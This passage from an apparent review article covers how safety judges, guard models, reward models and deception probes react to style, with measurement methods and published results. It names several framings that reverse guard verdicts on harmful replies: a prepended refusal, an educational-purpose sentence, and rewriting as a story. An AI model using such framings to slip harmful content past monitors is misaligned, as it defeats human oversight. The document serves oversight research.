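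The objection fails for oversight because people who rely on a classifier instead of reading the text need to know whether the instructions would work, whether the proof is valid or whether the model lied, not whether the text is appealing. Human approval is evidence about those things only to the extent that the raters could judge them. A rater who can't follow a proof may well choose the better-presented one, and a reward model that reproduces this choice predicts the rater correctly but doesn't help check proofs.

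A classifier's response to style is an error only relative to a stated target property. For a safety judge or guard model, the target is usually usable harmful content, or whatever else the written policy forbids. For a reward model or judge that checks answers, the target is correctness, so it is an error if length or formatting makes a worse answer score higher than a better one. For a deception detector, the target is whether the model is lying or misleading, so how confident the model sounds can be legitimate evidence. If the target is human preference, the error is the difference between how the classifier responds to style and how people do.

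## How reliance on style is measured

Once researchers have decided what a classifier is supposed to judge, they can measure its reliance on style in six main ways. One tests the benchmark without using the classifier. The other five examine how the classifier's verdicts vary with style, and most of the work in these is keeping everything else constant or correcting for whatever else varies.

### A style-only baseline

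The cheapest check needs no oversight classifier. Take a labelled benchmark, reduce each reply to a few counts, such as its words, punctuation marks and hedges, and fit a small model that predicts the label from the counts alone:

P(unsafe) = sigmoid(a · length + b · punctuation + c · hedges + d)

Part of the benchmark is used to fit the weights a, b, c and d. The accuracy on the rest shows how much of the benchmark a program could solve without understanding it. If the benchmark has paired replies, the inputs are the differences between the two replies' counts.

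Gururangan and colleagues built an early baseline of this kind, a classifier that labelled sentence pairs from only one of the two sentences. But it used words, which carry topic as well as style. Simple counts, such as the number of words, are cruder but easier to interpret. In *chatbot arena analysis*, the blogger ascl1u used 11 such features, including word count, sentence length and reading grade, to compare the winning and losing chatbot replies in about 140,000 human votes.

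The baseline is most useful for splitting the test set. Suppose the counts alone give the right label for 800 of 1,000 replies, and two guard models each get 880 right:

| | 800 replies the counts get right | 200 replies the counts get wrong | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 784 correct (98%) | 96 correct (48%) | 88% |
| Guard B | 720 correct (90%) | 160 correct (80%) | 88% |

The guards have the same overall score, but Guard A is no better than a coin toss on the replies whose style is misleading.

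A high baseline shows that a good score on the benchmark is weak evidence of understanding, but not that any particular guard uses those counts. A low baseline is reassuring only about the features it counts, and tone is hard to count. A fixed rule can serve as a similar baseline without training. Zhou and colleagues ran their list of refusal phrases alongside the language models. On unaltered replies, the list agreed with one of the judges only 59.9% of the time, so a judge that merely matched phrases would have stood out on their data.

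### Fixed content with added text

A more direct method is to restyle a reply, most cleanly by adding fixed text before or after it, and see whether the verdict changes. For harmful replies, the flip rate is

flip rate = P(verdict is "safe" with the added text | the reply is harmful, and the verdict was "unsafe" without it)

For refusals, the roles of "safe" and "unsafe" are reversed. Researchers need to test both harmful replies and refusals, because a judge that called everything unsafe would have a flip rate of zero on harmful replies.

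Here is an invented case. A judge reads 300 harmful replies and correctly calls 280 of them unsafe. The researcher then adds the same disapproving comment to every reply and runs the judge again:

| | "Unsafe" with the comment | "Safe" with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" without it (280) | 266 | 14 |
| "Safe" without it (20) | 2 | 18 |

The flip rate is 14/280, or 5%. Two harmful replies that were missed before are now caught, so the number caught falls by only 12, and the share caught falls from 93.3% to 89.3%.

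Some of these changes could be noise. The exact McNemar test uses only the 16 replies whose verdict changed. If the comment had no effect, the two verdicts on each reply would amount to two runs of the same judge, and a change would be equally likely in either direction. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 is then the same as for 16 tosses of a fair coin:

p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 2^16 ≈ 0.004

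The numbers in the bracket count the ways of getting zero, one or two heads, and the factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. Testing nine kinds of added text on one judge can produce small p-values by luck, so Zhou and colleagues apply Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of the nine p-values by nine. In the invented case, that gives about 0.038, still below the usual limit of 0.05.

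McNemar's test detects whether flips favor one direction, but it doesn't compare the flip rate with the judge's ordinary inconsistency. To measure that inconsistency, called the noise floor, the researcher scores the unaltered replies several times. A noise floor of 1% would explain about 3 flips among the 280 replies, far fewer than 14. Zhou and colleagues count a flip rate as real only if its whole 95% confidence interval, computed by resampling the replies 5,000 times, lies above the floor. For 14 flips in 280, the interval runs from roughly 2.5% to 7.5%, so the effect in this invented example would count as real.

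They also measure the floor cautiously, scoring each reply three times and counting it as inconsistent unless all three verdicts agree. If a judge labels a reply unsafe with probability q, the probability that two runs differ is 2q(1 − q), while the probability that three runs do not all agree is 3q(1 − q). The measured floor is therefore 1.5 times the rate at which noise alone would change a verdict between two runs.

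Added text can also make a judge less consistent. One judge tested by Zhou and colleagues gave inconsistent verdicts on 10% of replies with a refusal added in front, and on 0.5% without it. For the largest effects, they therefore also scored the restyled replies three times and took the majority verdict, so any flips that remain are stable errors.

Adding text to a reply gives the clearest evidence of a classifier error, at least when the addition changes only the tone, because the content clearly stays the same. But this method can't make a reply shorter or blunter.

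### Rewritten pairs

Testing those changes requires rewriting the reply, usually with a language model, which tends to change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it had been asked to change. If a reward model gives the rewritten reply a higher score, the reason could be the intended change or the corrected typos.

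RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, corrects for this by rewriting twice. The aim is to find the average effect of an attribute, such as length or cheerfulness, on the reward r. Take a reply y that has the attribute. The language model rewrites it without the attribute, giving y′, and then rewrites y′ to put the attribute back, giving y″. There are now two ways to estimate the effect:

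single rewrite: r(y) − r(y′)

RATE: r(y″) − r(y′)

The single-rewrite estimate compares an original with a rewritten text, so it also includes the effects of any other changes the rewriter made. RATE compares two rewritten texts, so the effects of changes the rewriter makes to both cancel out. For a reply that starts without the attribute, the formula is r(y′) − r(y″), and the final estimate is the average over all replies.

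Reber and colleagues tested this by estimating the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should not change the reward. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review, with errors in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite, which made it start with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward. RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. As the researchers raised the share of misspelled words, RATE stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from it. So did the naive estimate, which is the average reward of reviews with the attribute minus that of reviews without it.

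Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions:

- The rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix a typing error when it adds the attribute as when it removes it.
- The reward is a sum of two parts, one for the unintended changes and one for the attribute and everything the rewriter leaves alone, with no interaction between them.

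The theorem is meant only to show that the method can work. The first assumption seems hard to meet for length, because lengthening a reply usually adds information and shortening it removes some. The change in information depends on whether the reply is lengthened or shortened, so it doesn't cancel, and the estimate combines the effect of length with the effect of information.

Even so, correcting for the rewriter's habits makes a large difference. Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found much larger length effects with the naive method than with RATE. They suggest that much of the length bias in earlier reports may have come from comparing long and short answers that also differed in other ways. RATE measures an average effect, though, so opposite effects on different replies can cancel out.

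Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, avoid that cancellation with absolute values. They took research ideas from 600 machine-learning conference papers and had a language model restyle each one in several ways, for example by making it wordier or more confident. Each idea also has a plain version and a paraphrase that keeps its meaning, which serves as the control for rewriting. Their style bias index is the average of

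| (score(restyled) − score(plain)) − (score(paraphrase) − score(plain)) |

The plain score cancels, so the index is the average absolute difference between the restyled score and the paraphrase score. Because the differences are absolute, random scoring errors don't average out, and a judge that ignored style but scored inconsistently would still have an index above zero. The 0.566 that Ji and colleagues report for ordinary judges therefore can't be interpreted without a noise floor, meaning the index that random errors alone would produce. Their wordy versions also "expand" the idea with extra detail, which may add substance.

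They warn that a judge that gave every idea the same score would have a style bias index of 0 and look perfectly unbiased. They therefore pair the index with a substance recognition rate. This is the share of pairs in which the judge scores an idea above a version with the support removed or a logical flaw inserted, or below a version with real information added. A judge that gave every idea the same score would have a recognition rate of 0.

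All of these tests require the researcher to name the style feature in advance. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, propose an algorithm that searches for the feature of a text with the largest causal effect on an outcome, among features that enough texts have and enough lack. The user can limit the search to style by specifying which content must stay the same. Their running example is the effect of course descriptions on enrolment. With a judge's score as the outcome, the search might find a style bias that nobody had thought to test, provided that it does separate style from content.

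### Style-conflict tests

A style-conflict test uses pairs of answers in which the better answer has the less attractive style. It measures whether style outweighs substance in the classifier's judgments, which matters more in practice than whether style has any effect.

The best-known test of reliance on style is *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. In most of RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both answers. For the chat section, the researchers used a jailbreak prompt to get GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its correct answers, and human annotators checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers to each problem and used known solutions and automatic tests to pick one right answer and one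 wrong one.

GPT-4o's usual answers were detailed and formatted in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. The researchers had it produce two more versions of each, one with the formatting removed and one cut down to a short summary. Three versions of the right answer against three of the wrong one make nine comparisons:

| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed and formatted |
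|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A comparison counts as correct if the right answer gets the higher reward, and the accuracy on each split is the average over its three cells. A reward model that ignored style would have the same accuracy on all three splits. One that responded only to style would score 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy therefore indicates how much a model relies on style, and Normal accuracy indicates how well it detects errors when style is roughly equal.

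A low Hard accuracy can mean that a reward model strongly favors style or that it detects errors poorly, and only the Normal score helps to distinguish the two. In an example from Liu, Yao and colleagues, a correct description of Schrödinger's cat got a reward of 4.48, the same sentence with one wrong technical term got 4.47, and a longer version with the same error got 4.66. The extra clause added only 0.19, but this decided the comparison because the error had lowered the reward by just 0.01.

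The size of the style difference also varies by subject. In the chat section, the short right answers average 40 tokens and the formatted wrong ones 489, about twelve times as many. In code, the averages are 503 and 658, so the wrong answers are only about 30% longer. The safety section departs from the one-author design in 284 of its 441 items, where GPT-4o wrote the refusal and a different model, with its safety training removed, wrote the harmful answer. A reward model could succeed on those items by recognising refusals. That may be one reason why the five unedited reward models tested in *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) averaged 85% on Hard safety items and 26% on Hard chat items.

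Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models when RM-Bench appeared, scored 46.6% on the benchmark's Hard split, slightly worse than guessing. Liu, Yao and colleagues also trained language models using some of the reward models and found that the reward models' RM-Bench scores correlated strongly with how well the trained models performed.

Liu, Miao and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from real, unedited replies and real votes, rather than from artificial material such as summaries or deliberate errors. They started from the public collection of about 140,000 votes and kept English, single-question, non-code comparisons with a clear winner. From these they selected pairs in which the losing reply was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much Markdown. The test is a sample of 1,000 of these pairs.

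Arena-StyleConflict has no rewriting errors, but its pairs were selected by how people voted, which makes low accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose that, in pairs where the replies differ in length, people choose the longer one 65% of the time and nothing else in the text helps to predict their choice. The most accurate predictor of their votes would always pick the longer reply, and it would score zero on a set made up only of the other 35%. A reward model that had correctly learned voters' usual taste would therefore also score low on Arena-StyleConflict, where the five unedited models averaged 33%. To show that a reward model favors longer replies more than voters do, researchers would also need its accuracy on pairs in which the voter chose the longer reply. The vote also counts as the right answer, so the set measures conflict between style and preference, whereas RM-Bench measures conflict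 between style and correctness.

Ji and colleagues' adversarial win rate is a third version, used for judges. It is the share of pairs in which the judge scores a sound idea in plain language higher than a hollow or flawed idea presented persuasively.

### Regression control

Leaderboards rank models using thousands of comparisons between replies that differ in both style and content. Rewriting all the replies would be impractical, so the organisers estimate the effect of style statistically and remove it from the ranking.

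AlpacaEval is an automatic leaderboard of this kind. A model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo as judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression to the judge's choices:

P(model m beats baseline b) = sigmoid(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x)

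The θ terms stand for the general quality of the two models. Δ is the difference in length between the answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and tanh limits the effect of very large differences. The last term allows for the difficulty of instruction x, since some models are better at some tasks. After fitting the weights, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. The result is an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

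They checked the correction by asking models to be brief or to give as much detail as possible. Before the correction, the baseline model's detailed answers beat its ordinary answers 64.3% of the time, and its brief answers beat them 22.9% of the time. After it, the figures were 51.6% and 41.9%. The correction narrowed the gap less for Claude 2.1, whose win rates ranged from 9.2% to 24.4% before it and from 18.2% to 30.3% after. Either the regression missed part of the length effect there, or the detailed answers really were better. Across all the models, the correction raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But it can also overcorrect. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, it gave concise answers a much higher win rate than human readers did.

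Controlling for length also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could shorten a model's answers to questions it handles badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length and discount them. Dubois and colleagues penalise large values of the length coefficient φ so that the regression attributes such losses to the model before length.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models from human votes. A user sees replies from two anonymous models and picks the better one. In August 2024 its organisers introduced style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with extra terms:

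P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here β is a model's strength, z lists the differences in style features between the two replies, and γ contains a weight for each feature. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headings, bold passages and lists. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the total length of the two replies, so replies of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, and replies of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. They then put the features on a common scale.

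Suppose that β_A − β_B is −0.2 and that the style term adds 0.4 because A's replies are longer and tidier. Then A wins 55% of the votes and ranks above B. With the style term at zero, A would win 45% and rank below B. When Li and colleagues controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest weight of the four style features.

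Arena still uses the method. According to its *FAQ*, the company chose the Bradley–Terry model partly because it is easy to extend with features such as those for style control. LMArena published the code behind the style-controlled rankings in *Arena-Rank*. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extends the control to emotional tone. Arena also began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models partway through, and found that votes in these comparisons favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies. On May 12, 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it added a term for each bias to the regression. Scale AI's competing leaderboard, described in the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, controls for length, Markdown and how long a reply takes to load.

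The main weakness is that styles are not assigned at random. The regression estimates γ mostly from cases in which the same model writes a longer or shorter reply than usual, and a reply may be longer because it has more substance. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where setting out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The regression attributes some of that improvement to length instead of to the model. For this reason, they call their analysis observational and say they want to run randomised trials. The method also uses one set of weights for every prompt, although Bu and colleagues found that readers want longer answers to some questions but not others.

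Regression could measure a judge's excess reliance on style more directly than either leaderboard does. Fitting the same equation separately to human votes and to a judge's verdicts on the same pairs would give a value of γ for each. If the voters and the judge have the same opportunity to respond to content, the confounding affects both values, and a much larger γ for the judge would suggest that it favours length more than people do.

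### Controls for deception detectors

A detector may react to the settings in which deception usually occurs, such as role-play. The simplest control for this is a set of honest examples that look deceptive. The researcher sets the detector's threshold using ordinary text, then measures the false positive rate on these examples. A detector that flags 1% of ordinary honest replies but 40% of the deceptive-looking ones is reacting to something other than deception. A good detector must also catch real lies at the same threshold.

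Gupta and colleagues built such sets from three kinds of case:

- Open falsehoods, in which the model is sarcastic or plays a game where every answer must be wrong.
- Limited characters, such as a medieval peasant, who says false things because of what the character doesn't know.
- Borrowed lies, which the model recites as an actor, translates or paraphrases.

Two published probes often had high false positive rates on these sets. The pattern of flags can suggest what a probe has learned. If it flags open falsehoods, it may be tracking whether a statement is false. If it flags only the borrowed lies, it is more likely responding to the vocabulary of deceptive scenes. Whether a flag is an error depends on what the probe is meant to detect. A detector of false statements would be right to flag the medieval peasant, but a detector of intent to mislead would be wrong.

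The other standard control is to test the detector on a kind of case it wasn't trained on. The researcher sorts the examples by kind (say, invented facts, role-play and concealed actions), trains on all kinds but one, tests on the remaining one and repeats this for each kind. A random split isn't enough, because many deception datasets reuse a few sentence patterns, which would appear in both the training and test data. The lowest AUROC is more informative than the average, since a monitored model might deceive in the way the detector handles worst. Gupta and colleagues cite work in which probes became unreliable when the test data added negations, changed the subject or moved from off-policy to on-policy text.

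A drop in performance on the held-out kind of deception doesn't prove that the detector relied on style, because different kinds may look different inside the model. Good results can also mislead if all the kinds share a cue. For example, if every lie in the data follows an instruction to lie, a probe that detects the instruction will pass every split. Separating deception from the cue requires a test in which the cue and the truth point to different answers, as in von Klinski and colleagues' tests, or one that keeps the text identical, as in Hollinsworth and colleagues' matched denials.

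Results for probes also depend on how the researcher turns many activations into one score. Some studies use only the last token of a reply. Others average over all the tokens, which can hide a short lie in a long, otherwise honest answer. Gupta and colleagues want researchers to vary these choices and report the results, so that readers can see whether an apparent failure comes from the probe's features or from the averaging.

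A probe's direction in activation space can predict lies without playing any part in producing them. To test whether it has a causal role, researchers can remove or strengthen that direction and see whether the model lies more or less. If the rate of lying doesn't change, the probe may still be a useful detector, but the experiment gives no reason to think that it detects the process that produces the lies.

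## Do safety judges and guard models change their verdict when only the style changes?

Most safety judges keep the same yes-or-no verdict when researchers add a disclaimer or an apology to a reply. Published figures for the effect of style still range from under 1% to 98%, both because a few judges are much weaker than the rest and because researchers have measured different things.

### Fixed text around an unchanged reply

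Zhou and colleagues ran the main test of yes-or-no verdicts in September 2026. They took 600 replies from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attempts to make chatbots answer harmful requests. Half the replies complied and half refused. They then added nine kinds of text to the replies, six that make a harmful reply sound safer and three that make a refusal sound dangerous. The eight judges were a list of refusal phrases, four general language models (one used twice, with different rubrics) and two guard models. The table shows the share of correct verdicts that the added text reversed. It omits the phrase list and the second rubric.

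| Judge | Harmful reply, refusal in front | Harmful reply, educational purpose in front | Harmful reply, ethical reflection in front | Refusals, worst of three kinds | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 3.6% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
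| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o-mini correctly called 291 of the 300 harmful replies unsafe. When a refusal was added to the start of each reply, 58 of those verdicts changed to "safe", and two replies it had missed changed to "unsafe". If every reply in the set began this way, the judge would label 78% of them unsafe instead of 97%, and an attack on a chatbot would look about a fifth less successful than it was.

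Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, was weaker against a different kind of text. Adding a sentence that gave the material an educational purpose reversed 34 of its 277 correct verdicts. Running the guard again would not help, because its verdicts on 11.9% of the replies changed in all three repeated runs. The flip rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b stayed within its noise floor for every kind of text. DeepSeek-Chat's noise floor was higher than any of its flip rates, so its results show only that it is an inconsistent judge.

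Of the 63 combinations of seven language-model judges and nine kinds of added text, only three showed a statistically significant shift towards more errors (the 19.9%, 12.3% and 8.3% in the table). Four showed a significant shift towards the correct verdict. For example, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 of the 23 harmful replies it had missed once a moralising comment followed the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught ten more harmful replies with a disclaimer in front, and also ten more with a passage of sham reasoning. A warning that the material is dangerous may make the danger more obvious. These judges are still responding to style, but someone who added such text to disguise a harmful reply would make it more likely to be caught.

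All three harmful shifts came from text that added claims. Additions that changed only the tone reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's and at most 0.6% of any other language model's. The rates for GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, the two weak judges, are four to five times the noise floor, so the effect is probably real, but no single tone-only addition made either judge significantly more lenient after correction for multiple tests. The most effective one, the ethical reflection, changed 14 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and five from "safe" to "unsafe". It seems to have made the judge less consistent as well as more lenient.

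The refusal's effect varied widely with the model that wrote the reply and with the subject. It reversed 39% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on replies from the open model Vicuna and 26% on those from Llama 2, but only 8% on replies from either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. By subject, it reversed 46% on disinformation, 44% on sexual content and none of the 17 on malware. Llama Guard 4's errors were also most common on disinformation and privacy, and it made none on malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends in with prose but not with code. Another possible reason is that working attack code is unmistakable, while it is harder to decide whether an invented news story is usable harmful content, so a small change in style is enough to reverse the verdict.

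The human check described earlier confirmed 90 errors, including all 44 cases in which a harmful reply had passed as safe. But about half of the 100 changed verdicts in that sample came from the phrase list, so at most about half could be mistakes by language models.

For most of the panel, disagreement between judges was a bigger problem than style. All eight gave the same verdict on only 55.5% of the unaltered replies, partly because the phrase list was crude. The judges also disagreed about which of the four chatbots was safest. Added text changed some of these rankings, but the chatbots' safety scores were so close that drawing a different sample of replies changed them too.

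The experiment tested only a small number of additions and did not include the strongest models. It also used replies from chatbots that were two generations old, and about 60% of those replies stop mid-sentence because the collection capped their length. The two most effective additions each combined more than one device, so it is unclear which devices caused the effect.

### Choosing between two replies

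Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reported much larger effects on a different task. They asked 11 judges, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3, to choose the safer of two replies or call a tie. In one test, the replies were identical except for an apology at the start of one, so the right answer was always a tie. The researchers measured the net win rate, which is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the reply with the apology minus the share in which it chose the one without.

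Nine of the 11 judges favoured the copy with an apology over the copy without one, by a net win rate of at least 39%. GPT-4 Turbo's net win rate for the apology was 98%. Command R preferred the copy without the apology by 49%, while the larger Command R Plus correctly declared a tie almost every time.

In the other test, the two replies came from different chatbots, and the researchers added an apology to every reply from one of them. This raised that chatbot's win rate by 15 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the largest effect, and by 13 with GPT-4o. With Mistral Large, which had favoured the apologetic copies by 39%, the win rate rose by one point.

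A simple model shows how one bias can produce such different numbers. Suppose a judge gives replies harm scores spread evenly between 0 and 10, and an apology lowers a reply's score by 0.2.

| Task | When the apology changes the outcome | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict, "unsafe" from 5 upwards | The original score is between 5 and 5.2 | 4% of "unsafe" verdicts change |
| Choice between two different replies | The apologetic reply was worse by less than 0.2 | Its win rate rises from 50% to 52% |
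| Choice between a reply and its apologetic copy | Always | The apologetic copy wins 100% of the time |

The style bonus is 0.2 in every row, but it decides the winner more often when the two replies are closer in content. The 98% figure therefore measures how consistently GPT-4 Turbo favoured an apology, but gives little indication of how much the apology mattered relative to a difference in content.

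The 15-point shift is the better guide to what would happen on a leaderboard, and it is still large. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that the gap between two models' scores is sometimes smaller than the effects they measured. Two well-behaved chatbots may also give very similar replies to the same harmful request, which would make the comparison more like one between identical texts.

The other style changes mattered less. Citing a made-up source usually lowered a reply's win rate, by up to 8 points, and a closing offer of further help had almost no effect. Swapping the order of the replies, which isn't a style change, moved win rates by as much as 29 points. The judges agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 62–71% of pairs, and on less than 60% of those about self-harm, so they made many mistakes even on text that hadn't been restyled. Combining judges with opposite leanings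 into a panel reduced the effects but did not remove all of them.

### Rewriting the whole reply

A sentence added at the front leaves most of a reply's style alone. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 replies completely, as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. Half of the replies were harmful. They tested four open safety classifiers: WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and the classifier that comes with the HarmBench safety benchmark. The stories had the largest effect:

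| Classifier | Harmful replies missed, original | Harmful replies missed, as stories | Harmless replies flagged, original | Harmless replies flagged, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| WildGuard | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

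The first three classifiers flagged fewer stories of both kinds, as if the narrative tone had raised their threshold for calling a reply unsafe. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. WildGuard's five extra misses could be due to chance, since an exact test gives p = 0.06 even if no verdict changed in the other direction. The formal news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses from 6 to 12 and hardly affected the others. Bulleted lists made all four slightly more accurate.

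Rewriting can remove content, so Eiras and colleagues had a person label the new versions without seeing the old labels. The new labels matched the old ones for every list and story and for 99% of the news versions. A story could have lost some useful detail and still count as harmful, which would make the harm harder to detect, but the person detected it from the same text the classifiers had.

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose by 24 percentage points, a larger change than any in Zhou and colleagues' 2026 panel, and the stories added no refusal or excuse. This suggests fixed additions underestimate how much a thorough change of style can affect a classifier's verdicts. The comparison isn't exact, because none of these four classifiers was in that panel.

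### Financial advice and violence

If style matters most in close calls, it should have more influence where it is unclear what counts as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared six judges on GPT-4o-mini's replies to two groups of questions. The first group had 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whether to hire someone. The second had 56 questions about violence, extremism, self-harm and crime.

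The researchers measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On whether a reply in English was safe, alpha was 0.60 for the violence group and −0.04 for advice. Raw agreement looks better, at 92% and 74%, because most judges called nearly every piece of advice safe and would often have agreed by chance.

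Some of the disagreement was about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it, a defensible standard that the other judges didn't apply. The violence questions also mostly drew refusals, which are easy to recognise as safe, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the question's subject from the effect of the kind of reply.

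To test the effect of style, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each piece of advice in ten ways, varying its formality, confidence, order and length. Four of the judges gave matching safety verdicts on 97–99% of the comparisons between versions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 matched on 85% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78%. These two also used the "unsafe" label more often than the others, and a judge that labels almost everything safe will mostly give matching verdicts even if style influences it.

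The lower figures could have causes other than style errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran the judges at their default settings, which allow some randomness, and did not measure how often verdicts change when the same text is judged again. Some of the rewrites also made the advice more confident or more cautious. A firm recommendation based on thin evidence may be less safe than a hedged one, so a different verdict could be justified.

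### Harmless text with alarming words

The opposite error is to flag harmless text because of its vocabulary. The standard test for this is XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024), which contains 250 harmless prompts with words associated with harm, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A classifier that has learned to treat the word "kill" as a sign of harm will flag that question.

How often a guard does so depends heavily on its training data. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained the same two small networks on each of three public safety datasets and then measured their false positive rates on XSTest:

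| Training data | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 40.0% | 22.0% |
| ToxicChat | 6.8% | 11.2% |
| WildGuardMix | 5.6% | 1.6% |

The smaller network's results varied sevenfold across datasets. The larger network did better than the smaller one on two datasets and worse on the third. The datasets probably differ in how many harmless prompts with alarming words they contain, but the experiment does not isolate that cause.

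Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested 13 guards, including widely used ones and their own LLaDA-Guard, on PHTest, a similar collection in which every prompt is harmless. The guards' accuracy ranged from 28% to 98%. Those figures mean little without the guards' performance on harmful text, so the table below includes F1 scores averaged over six other datasets. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the guard catches.

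| Guard | Harmless prompts correctly passed | Average F1 on mixed datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 98% | 36 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 93% | 76 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 88% | 85 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 80% | 83 |
| WildGuard | 77% | 85 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28% | 70 |

How often a guard flags harmless prompts depends on how readily it flags prompts in general, as well as on its reliance on alarming words. ShieldGemma 27B rarely flags harmless prompts that contain such words, but its F1 score suggests that it rarely flags anything at the usual threshold. WildGuard and LLaDA-Guard do almost equally well on the mixed datasets but differ by 11 percentage points on the harmless prompts, which is better evidence that WildGuard overreacts to alarming words.

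Lek and colleagues tested guard models on harmless prompts containing varying numbers of words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a text. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian flagged more of the prompts as the number of these words rose, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none.

The researchers also revealed XSTest prompts to each guard a tenth at a time. Several guards' harm scores jumped from low to near the maximum when one fragment was added. In an example about credit card details, moving that phrase within the prompt could reverse the verdict. A jump can be reasonable, because a half-finished request can look dangerous until its harmless ending arrives, but it is a mistake if the score doesn't fall once the guard has processed the rest.

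Lek and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a guard only for predicting one verdict word and so lets it ignore most of the text. LLaDA-Guard instead compares how well each label accounts for the whole text:

score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

A positive score means "unsafe". Every word contributes to the score, so a single fragment is less likely to decide the verdict. The researchers designed several of these tests to show the strengths of their own guard, and on PHTest both Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 raised fewer false alarms than that guard did.

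### When the instructions say to look past the words

A model may flag mild or quoted language even when its written policy exempts that language. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models one criterion at a time. The three criteria were offensive wording (except mild, joking or quoted expressions), the author's harmful intent, and usable instructions for causing harm.

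On a set of public comments, the models caught 83–94% of the texts that broke the rule on wording. Their overall accuracy was only 57–63%, because they also flagged many comments that the exception protected.

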